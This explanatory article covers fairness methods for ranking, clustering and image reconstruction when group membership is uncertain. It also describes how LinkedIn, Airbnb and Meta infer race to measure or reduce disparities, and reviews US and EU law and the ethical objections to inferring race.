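*Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) considers an employer who wants to rank people fairly using probabilities of each person's group membership. It assumes that these probabilities are correct and independent between people. For every k, the employer limits how many members of each group may appear in the top k places. With two groups and equal representation, the limit for each group is k ÷ 2.

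No ranking can reliably meet such limits near the top. If everyone has a probability of 0.5, there is a 50% chance that the first two people belong to the same group, which puts that group at twice its limit. Chance matters less further down. A group's share of the top k typically differs from one half by about 50 ÷ √k percentage points, which is 16 points for the top 10 and 5 points for the top 100.

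Mehrotra and Vishnoi therefore allow a tolerance that shrinks as 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors. Their method considers rankings whose expected group counts stay within the relaxed limits and looks for the one with the highest total usefulness. They prove that, with high probability, the actual counts are also close to the limits, and that no method could guarantee much less deviation.

The constants in the theorem are too large for it to be useful for short lists. With 25 places, two groups and a 5% chance of failure, it allows a group to exceed its limit by more than 25 times that limit, but even a group that filled every place would have only twice its limit. Mehrotra and Vishnoi used a much smaller tolerance in their experiments, without a guarantee.

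The experiments show that an employer who uses each person's most likely label can produce a less fair ranking than one made with no fairness constraint. In a simulation, the labels were wrong for 40% of the people labelled as minority members and 10% of those labelled as majority members. On a scale where 1 means equal representation throughout the list, a ranking with no fairness constraint scored 0.75. Three existing fair-ranking methods that relied on the labels scored at most 0.68 under strict limits. The new method scored about 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the maximum usefulness.

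It also did best on image search results and on a list of chess players, even though the probabilities were badly calibrated. Only 31% of the chess players with a probability above 0.75 of being non-White men actually were. On the images, it scored only slightly higher than the best of the three older methods, 0.81 against 0.77.

Independence holds by design if the labels come from randomised response. It is less plausible for BISG, whose errors tend to be in the same direction for people in the same county.

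### Clusters

Clustering divides people into sets with similar characteristics. A bank might cluster its customers and give each cluster a different offer. Fair clustering requires every cluster to have roughly the same proportion of each group as the whole population, so that no offer goes mainly to one group.

Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Fair Clustering*, apply this requirement to expected shares. For every cluster, the sum of the members' probabilities must satisfy

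lower limit × cluster size ≤ Σ p ≤ upper limit × cluster size

The algorithm first runs an ordinary clustering method to choose a centre for each cluster. It then reassigns people to these centres, minimising a measure of how far people are from their centres while meeting the limits. In the version called k-centre, this measure is the largest distance between any person and their centre.

If the ordinary method's objective value is at most α times the minimum, the fair clustering's value is at most α + 2 times the minimum for any clustering that meets the limits. Good methods for k-centre have α = 2, so the fair clustering's value is at most four times that minimum. The reassignment can split a person between clusters, so a final rounding step puts each person in one cluster. With two groups, rounding changes each cluster's expected number of group members by at most one.

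The same algorithm handles age by keeping each cluster's average age within limits. This condition is again linear, so it allows one cluster of 40-year-olds and another split equally between 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds.

For three or more groups, Esmaeili and colleagues assume that clusters are large. They randomly assign each person to a group according to that person's probabilities, then apply a method for known groups. The running time can double with each additional cluster, which corrects their original claim of a faster time.

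On data about 4,521 bank customers, with marital status as the sensitive attribute, ordinary clustering violated the fairness limits by up to 25 people in expectation. The fair version violated them by less than one person and increased the objective being minimized by at most 2%. Assigning each person their most likely label instead increased the objective much more, and it can make the problem impossible to solve. For example, if everyone has a 0.51 probability of belonging to the same group, everyone gets that group's label and no cluster can be balanced.

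### When the expected share is right and the cluster is not

Suppose everyone in a cluster has a probability of 0.5, and the bank wants each group's share to be between 40% and 60%. The expected share is 50%. The table shows the chance that the actual share is outside the limits.

| People in the cluster | If memberships are independent | If all belong to the same unknown group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
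| 10 | 34% | 100% |
| 100 | 4% | 100% |

Larger clusters solve the problem only if memberships are close to independent. Clustering makes this less likely because it puts similar people together. If the features used for clustering contain information about group membership that the probabilities omit, members of one group tend to end up in the same cluster.

Duppala, Luque and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets*, make the same objection with an example of 14 people. Esmaeili is also one of the authors. Their alternative uses recorded labels and asks the bank for the largest number of labels, m, that could be wrong in each direction. Every cluster must then meet the limits even if all the errors are in that cluster:

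(recorded members + m) ÷ cluster size ≤ upper limit

(recorded members − m) ÷ cluster size ≥ lower limit

If m is 10 and the limits are 40% and 60%, every cluster needs at least 100 people. With fewer, 10 errors could push even a perfectly balanced cluster outside the limits. For k-centre, the algorithm's largest distance from a person to their cluster's centre is at most three times the smallest possible under these conditions. Rounding can break the limits by a small fraction that shrinks as m grows.

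In tests on three datasets, this method kept violations at or near zero, while violations under the two older methods reached 60 percentage points. The robust method had a higher clustering cost, and it formed fewer clusters as m increased. To test the method of Esmaeili and colleagues, Duppala and colleagues sometimes changed the labels of all members of a group in a cluster at once. The results show how much damage correlated errors can do, but not how common they are.

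### Reconstructed images

Software that turns a blurred photograph into a sharp one has to invent details, and it may give the person the appearance of a different race. In lending, fairness usually requires the decision to be unrelated to group. Here, the output should match the group of the person in the photograph. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes two definitions:

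- Representation Demographic Parity requires the chance that a reconstruction shows the correct group to be the same for every group.
- Conditional Proportional Representation requires the reconstructions of a given blurred image to show each group as often as the originals that could have produced it.

Suppose 100 originals produce the same blurred image, and 80 of them show people from group 1 and 20 show people from group 2. Software that always picks the most likely group gets the group right for all 80 people in group 1 and none of the 20 in group 2. Posterior sampling draws a reconstruction at random according to how likely each original is. Its reconstructions show people from group 1 in 80% of cases, as the second definition requires.

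The first definition fails because the reconstruction shows the correct group for 80% of group 1 but only 20% of group 2. To make these chances equal, the software would have to show each group half the time, which breaks the second definition, so the two are incompatible for this image.

The first definition also depends on how one draws the groups. Suppose someone divides group 1 into two subgroups of 40 people. The first definition now requires each of the three groups to appear in a third of the reconstructions. The original group 1 then appears two thirds of the time, so the original two groups no longer have parity. Posterior sampling produces the three groups 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, which satisfies the second definition under both groupings.

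*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* proves that posterior sampling is the only algorithm that achieves Conditional Proportional Representation without knowing the groups. Not needing a list of groups matters when people disagree about racial categories.

Its experiments included pictures of cats and dogs. An earlier method, PULSE, favoured the majority. In one test it got almost all the cats and a few dogs wrong, and in another it got almost all the dogs wrong but none of the cats. Posterior sampling's errors were relatively balanced. When the input was a single pixel, posterior sampling guessed at random, while PULSE still favoured the majority.

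Equal numbers of errors in each direction can still affect a larger share of the minority. In the example with 100 originals, posterior sampling would on average show 16 people from group 1 as members of group 2, and 16 from group 2 as members of group 1. That is a fifth of the larger group and four fifths of the smaller one. The 80% and 20% probabilities also come from a model of what people look like, so if its training photographs contain too few people from group 2, the reconstructions will too.

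## Who uses inferred or private group membership, and what are the objections?

LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta have built systems to measure racial disparities among American users whose race they mostly do not know. The US consumer finance regulator had earlier used BISG to bring cases against lenders. LinkedIn has published a detailed account of its methods, including two tests of AI systems in everyday use.

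### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn uses AI to rank candidates for recruiters and to recommend jobs. About 6% of its US members have reported their race, and they may differ from the rest. Osoba and colleagues first tried to correct the self-reports statistically for any differences. The corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias but did not reliably show its size. LinkedIn therefore uses BISG, with 2010 census tables and six racial categories, to estimate race for other members.

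LinkedIn splits each measurement between two teams. The testing team holds the race probabilities, and the product team holds results from the AI system under test, such as how relevant each recommendation turned out to be. The procedure is meant to stop either team from seeing both kinds of data for the same member.

1. The testing team randomises the self-reports with ε = 4.5, which changes 5.26% of them, and combines them with the BISG probabilities.
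2. It lowers any probability above 0.825 by a small random amount, so that self-reports do not stand out from BISG's estimates.
3. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own key. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so the testing team can match doubly encrypted IDs across the two files without reading them. It then deletes the IDs.
4. The product team encrypts its results with a method that still allows addition, and multiplication by known numbers. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by a race probability and adds up the products.
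5. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get a weighted average for each group.

Before the last step, the testing team multiplies both totals by the same secret number. For example, if two members have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 of being Black, and results of 1 and 0, the probability-weighted results total 0.7 and the probabilities total 0.9. With a secret number of 13, the product team sees 9.1 and 11.7, and dividing the first by the second still gives the correct average of 0.78.

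The randomisation alone gives weak protection, since ε = 4.5 allows a given report to be up to 90 times as likely from a member of one group as from a member of another. It can still distort results for small groups. If 100 of 10,000 respondents are Native American, about 95 of them keep that label and about 104 other people receive it, so about half the people labelled Native American are not. Osoba and colleagues describe no correction for this, although the flipping rates are known. The overall effect is limited because self-reports cover so few members.

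Most of the protection comes from encryption, deletion and internal rules, such as legal approval and minimum group sizes. But both teams work for LinkedIn, which already has the names and locations that BISG needs. Encryption protects the self-reports and each measurement, but it cannot stop LinkedIn from running BISG for another purpose.

### Two production tests

The first test covered a system that ranks members. To get enough data, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one "historically marginalized" group and compared it with everyone else.

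The test looks at pairs of candidates in neighbouring positions. Let d be the relevance of the higher candidate minus that of the lower one, measured after the fact. For candidates from group a ranked just above candidates from group b, the test calculates

Σ d × P(higher candidate in a) × P(lower candidate in b) ÷ Σ P(higher candidate in a) × P(lower candidate in b)

A negative value means that the lower-ranked candidates were more relevant on average, which suggests that the ranking favoured group a. LinkedIn found no statistically significant negative values in the top six positions, whichever of the two groups was treated as group a, and classified the system as having low bias.

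In the second test, LinkedIn checked whether a recommendation system gave members of different groups equally good recommendations. The measure of quality is 1 when the most relevant items come first, and falls as they move down the list. LinkedIn compared all six racial categories, and the categories' 96% confidence intervals overlapped, so this system also counted as having low bias.

But every group's quality score was below 80% of the score for the system's full test data. The groups cannot all score below the average for everyone tested, because that average is a weighted average of their scores. Osoba and colleagues conclude that the people tested differed from the system's usual users, most likely because LinkedIn had to exclude members outside the United States and in some states with stricter privacy laws.

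### How much the tests show

Neither test found a significant disparity, but Osoba and colleagues do not publish the group estimates or the interval widths. Readers therefore cannot tell how large a gap the tests could have missed.

Requiring intervals not to overlap is also a strict standard of proof. If two separate groups each have a margin of error of 5 points, their estimates must differ by more than 10 points to meet it. An ordinary test would require a difference of about 7. Some strictness is reasonable with six groups, because there are 15 pairs in which a difference could arise by chance. The intervals also don't account for any error in the race probabilities.

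That error matters because both tests use weighted averages. As with loan approvals, such averages understate a gap between groups if members of one group get worse results than other people with the same surname and location.

The ranking test can hide a disparity even when the probabilities are fairly informative. Suppose that when a marginalised candidate ranks just below one from outside the group, the lower candidate is more relevant by 0.10. In every other kind of neighbouring pair, the higher candidate is more relevant by 0.10. Half the candidates have a 0.8 probability of belonging to the marginalised group, half have a 0.2 probability, and neighbours' group memberships are independent. Only 46% of the weight falls on the pairs that the test is meant to examine, so it estimates the higher candidate's average relevance advantage at about +0.01 instead of −0.10, and the system passes.

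A further problem arises when candidates' group memberships are correlated. If neighbours in the ranking always belonged to the same group, there would be no mixed pairs, but the formula would still produce a result for them. Such correlation may occur because a ranking model may put similar candidates next to each other. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independence and leave open the size and direction of the resulting error.

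A ranking can also pass the test while holding one group to a higher standard. Suppose candidates from group a who rank just above candidates from group b are better by 0.01 on average, while candidates from group b who rank just above candidates from group a are better by 0.20. Both values are positive, so the ranking passes. The difference might have an innocent explanation, but it deserves investigation.

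LinkedIn has a third measure, for false positives, which neither production test used. It divides false positives by all members of a group instead of by those whose actual outcome was negative. This can reverse a comparison:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual negatives | 200 | 800 |
| False positives | 20 | 40 |
| Usual false positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| LinkedIn's measure | 2% | 4% |

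LinkedIn's figure is a meaningful measure of how common false flags are within a group, but it is not the error rate that equalised odds compares.

Osoba and colleagues also ran the ranking test on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers. The encrypted results were correct to within 0.0003. They made race probabilities independent of relevance in these data, so the test shows that the arithmetic is accurate but not that the system can detect bias.

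In another demonstration, LinkedIn's weighted estimates were that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. An earlier analysis of self-reports alone gave 34.6% and 33.4%. The weighted gap was slightly larger in this case (1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2), but the two analyses covered different populations.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb measures the race that other people perceive a user to be. In an email to users, *How you can help us fight discrimination*, the company said it wanted to address discrimination based on perception. An outside partner looks at a user's profile photo and first name and records the race they suggest. Airbnb says a specialised team receives these judgements only after the photo, the name and anything else that could identify the account have been removed.

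Airbnb's data must also satisfy two rules, which Badrinarayanan and colleagues contrast with LinkedIn's randomisation. Under k-anonymity, at least k people must share each combination of recorded details. Under p-sensitivity, the people who share a combination must have at least p different perceived races among them, so that finding someone's combination does not reveal their race. Unlike differential privacy, these rules do not limit what an attacker with other information could learn.

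Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives the share of attempted bookings that succeeded:

| Perceived race of guest | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

The gap nearly halved in percentage points, but mostly because bookings failed less often for everyone. Bookings by guests perceived as Black failed 1.46 times as often as those by guests perceived as White in 2021, and still 1.37 times as often in 2023.

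These figures do not isolate discrimination by hosts. They include Instant Book reservations, which need no approval from the host, and guests with past reviews find it easier to book. Airbnb attributes the improvement partly to wider access to Instant Book and to clearer reminders for hosts to answer requests, but reports no comparison group that would separate the effects of these changes.

Lighthouse still appears to be running. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024), a page on its website, describes the project in the present tense, though the latest results it lists are from the December 2024 report.

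### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta built its system to settle a lawsuit in which the US government accused it of showing housing advertisements in a discriminatory way. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, the June 2022 settlement required Meta to stop using one advertising tool and pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. Meta also had to reduce racial and other disparities caused by its software for choosing who sees each housing advertisement.

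The resulting Variance Reduction System (VRS) estimates the racial make-up of an advertisement's viewers and compares it with that of the people eligible to see it. It then adjusts delivery to bring the two closer. Like LinkedIn, Meta uses BISG. Badrinarayanan and colleagues explain that Meta adds noise to the combined results instead of to individual answers, and has outside organisations help with the encrypted calculation.

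VRS therefore acts on its estimates, while LinkedIn and Airbnb say they use theirs only for measurement. Acting on estimates makes errors more consequential. If BISG misses many Black users in wealthy areas, VRS could match the estimated racial shares and still show the advertisement to too few of those users.

Meta's system had more outside supervision than the other two. Marketing Dive reported that Meta and the Justice Department had chosen the consulting firm Guidehouse to check compliance. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has continued to run VRS since then.

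| | LinkedIn | Airbnb | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race data | BISG and some self-reports | Perception of photos and first names | BISG |
| Main privacy method | Encryption, randomised self-reports | Removal of identifying details | Encryption, noise in combined results |
| Use | Measures AI systems | Measures booking success | Adjusts advertisement delivery |
| Status | In use in 2026 | Apparently in use | Unclear since June 2026 |

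### Ally and the dispute over BISG

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used BISG to look for discrimination in car loans, because lenders did not record borrowers' race. Its best-known case was against Ally, a large car lender. In 2013 Ally agreed to pay $98 million, including $80 million in compensation for borrowers, to settle claims by the CFPB and the Justice Department. The agencies alleged that Ally's policies let car dealers add more to the interest rates of Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers than to those of similar White borrowers. Ally did not admit wrongdoing.

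Lenders and their supporters in Congress argued that errors in BISG had exaggerated such disparities. The criticism was plausible, but an agency's use of BISG doesn't by itself show that its estimate was too high, because the direction of the error depends partly on how the analyst uses the probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that, for mortgages, assigning each person a group label can overstate the same gaps that weighting by the probabilities understates.

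In 2018 Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on lending through car dealers. This did not forbid the use of BISG.

### American law in late 2026

These estimates mattered legally in large part because of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a lender could break the law with a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the policy had a legitimate business justification. Proof of intent was unnecessary, so a reliable estimate of the gap could be central to a case.

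The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces this principle, known in lending as the "effects test", to a 1977 version of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The center opposes the changes that followed. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement.

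The CFPB did this for lending in April 2026 with a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau's position in the rule is that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, and the rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

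The change especially affects loans like those in the running example. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists unsecured personal loans, credit cards and car finance among the areas most affected. Residential mortgage lenders still risk disparate-impact claims under the separate Fair Housing Act.

State laws also remain in force. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

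The federal rule also faces legal challenges. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for NCLC, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

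For personal loans, the federal bureau no longer treats an unjustified disparity as a violation in itself. An American bank can still have reasons to estimate disparities, such as state law or concern about intentional discrimination.

### European law

Measuring bias can conflict with protecting sensitive data. European data protection law gives special protection to data about racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and some other traits. Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data as an exception, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most AI for credit scoring and recruitment.

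The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the protected data and limit their reuse. It must not share them with other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Age and sex are not specially protected categories, so a developer does not need this exception to study them, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

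In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems, and to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them.

LinkedIn's method would be hard to copy in Europe even if the law allowed it. BISG relies on detailed census tables with uniform racial categories. Osoba and colleagues point out that the categories relevant to discrimination vary between European countries, and may involve migration status, religion, or Roma or African descent.

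### Mislabelling and stereotypes

One objection is that guessing a person's race or gender is wrong even if nobody acts on the guess. Guessing treats a name, a face or a neighbourhood as a sign of what someone must be, and it can contradict how that person identifies. Software that infers gender from first names usually has only two categories, so it can't classify a non-binary person correctly. A probability of 0.5 doesn't solve this, because it means that the two categories are equally likely, not that the person belongs partly to each.

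LinkedIn responds by not giving anyone a single label. It calculates probabilities when it needs them, combines them into group averages and then deletes the probabilities. For the same reason, it rejected storing randomised self-reports, which would have meant keeping a table of deliberately false racial labels.

This protects individuals from a lasting false record, but it still uses the same categories. The 2010 tables that LinkedIn uses have no separate category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. The US government added one to its standard in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Until companies change their methods, these people's data will count toward other groups' averages, which hides any disparity specific to them.

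Errors in the probabilities also give some people too little weight in group averages. A Black member with a common surname in a mostly White area contributes little to the estimate for Black members, so the estimate mainly reflects people whose name and neighbourhood fit the expected pattern.

### Reuse and consent

A company could collect race data to detect discrimination and later use the same data to discriminate. Osoba and colleagues list this among the main risks, along with identifying individuals from combined results and losing users' trust. They note that these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect.

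Deleting data or storing it separately reduces the risk from information that people have volunteered, but it helps less with inferred race, because a company can estimate race again. Protection against reuse therefore depends more on laws, internal rules and outside checks than on cryptography.

Inferring group membership is harder to defend on grounds of consent, because someone who leaves a question about race blank may not want the company to estimate the answer. LinkedIn and Airbnb let people opt out, but include them by default. When Airbnb announced Lighthouse, it told American users that it might randomly select their photos and first names unless they had opted out.

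The practical argument for this arrangement is that voluntary answers leave too many gaps, as LinkedIn's survey did. But opting out can also bias the results. If people who have experienced discrimination are more likely to distrust the company and opt out, the remaining data will make its system look fairer than it is. A company that relies on opting out therefore needs to tell people clearly what it does, and should report how many have opted out.

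### Perceived and self-identified race

Airbnb and LinkedIn use different standards to decide which group a person belongs to, and each standard is better for measuring some kinds of discrimination than others. Suppose Airbnb hosts decline 20% of booking requests from guests they perceive as Black and 10% of requests from everyone else.

| | Perceived as Black | Not perceived as Black | Declined |
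|---|---|---|---|
| 100 guests who identify as Black | 80 | 20 | 18.0% |
| 900 other guests | 20 | 880 | 10.2% |

The gap is 10 points by perceived race but 7.8 by self-identified race. The self-reports are also correct, but they reflect the experience of everyone who identifies as Black, including people whom hosts do not perceive as Black.

A lending model that never receives a photo or a name doesn't rely on anyone's perception of the applicant. Approval rates may still differ by race because of differences in income, wealth or neighbourhood, and self-identified race is usually a better standard than perceived race for measuring those gaps. BISG is designed to estimate self-reported race, so it would be a poor substitute for data on how Airbnb hosts perceive race.

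Airbnb's partner may perceive a guest differently from the host who made the decision. The partner may also judge from a photo that the host had not seen, because Airbnb has changed when hosts can see guests' photos.

### The case for measuring

The main reply to all these objections is that a company cannot correct a disparity it does not know about. If it stops estimating race, its systems may keep treating groups differently without anyone being able to show it.

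Airbnb provides the clearest example of a measurement that led to a change. In 2022 it reported that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews than guests perceived as White or Asian, and having reviews makes it easier to book. Without needing to know any particular guest's race, Airbnb then made it easier to add fellow travellers to a reservation, so that the whole party could receive reviews and not only the person who booked.

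The argument is weaker when a measurement could easily miss the disparity. A company may treat a finding of "low bias" as a reason to stop looking, which would be worse than admitting that it does not know. If the company published the estimated gaps, their margins of error and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect, outsiders could judge whether the benefit justifies inferring people's race without asking them.
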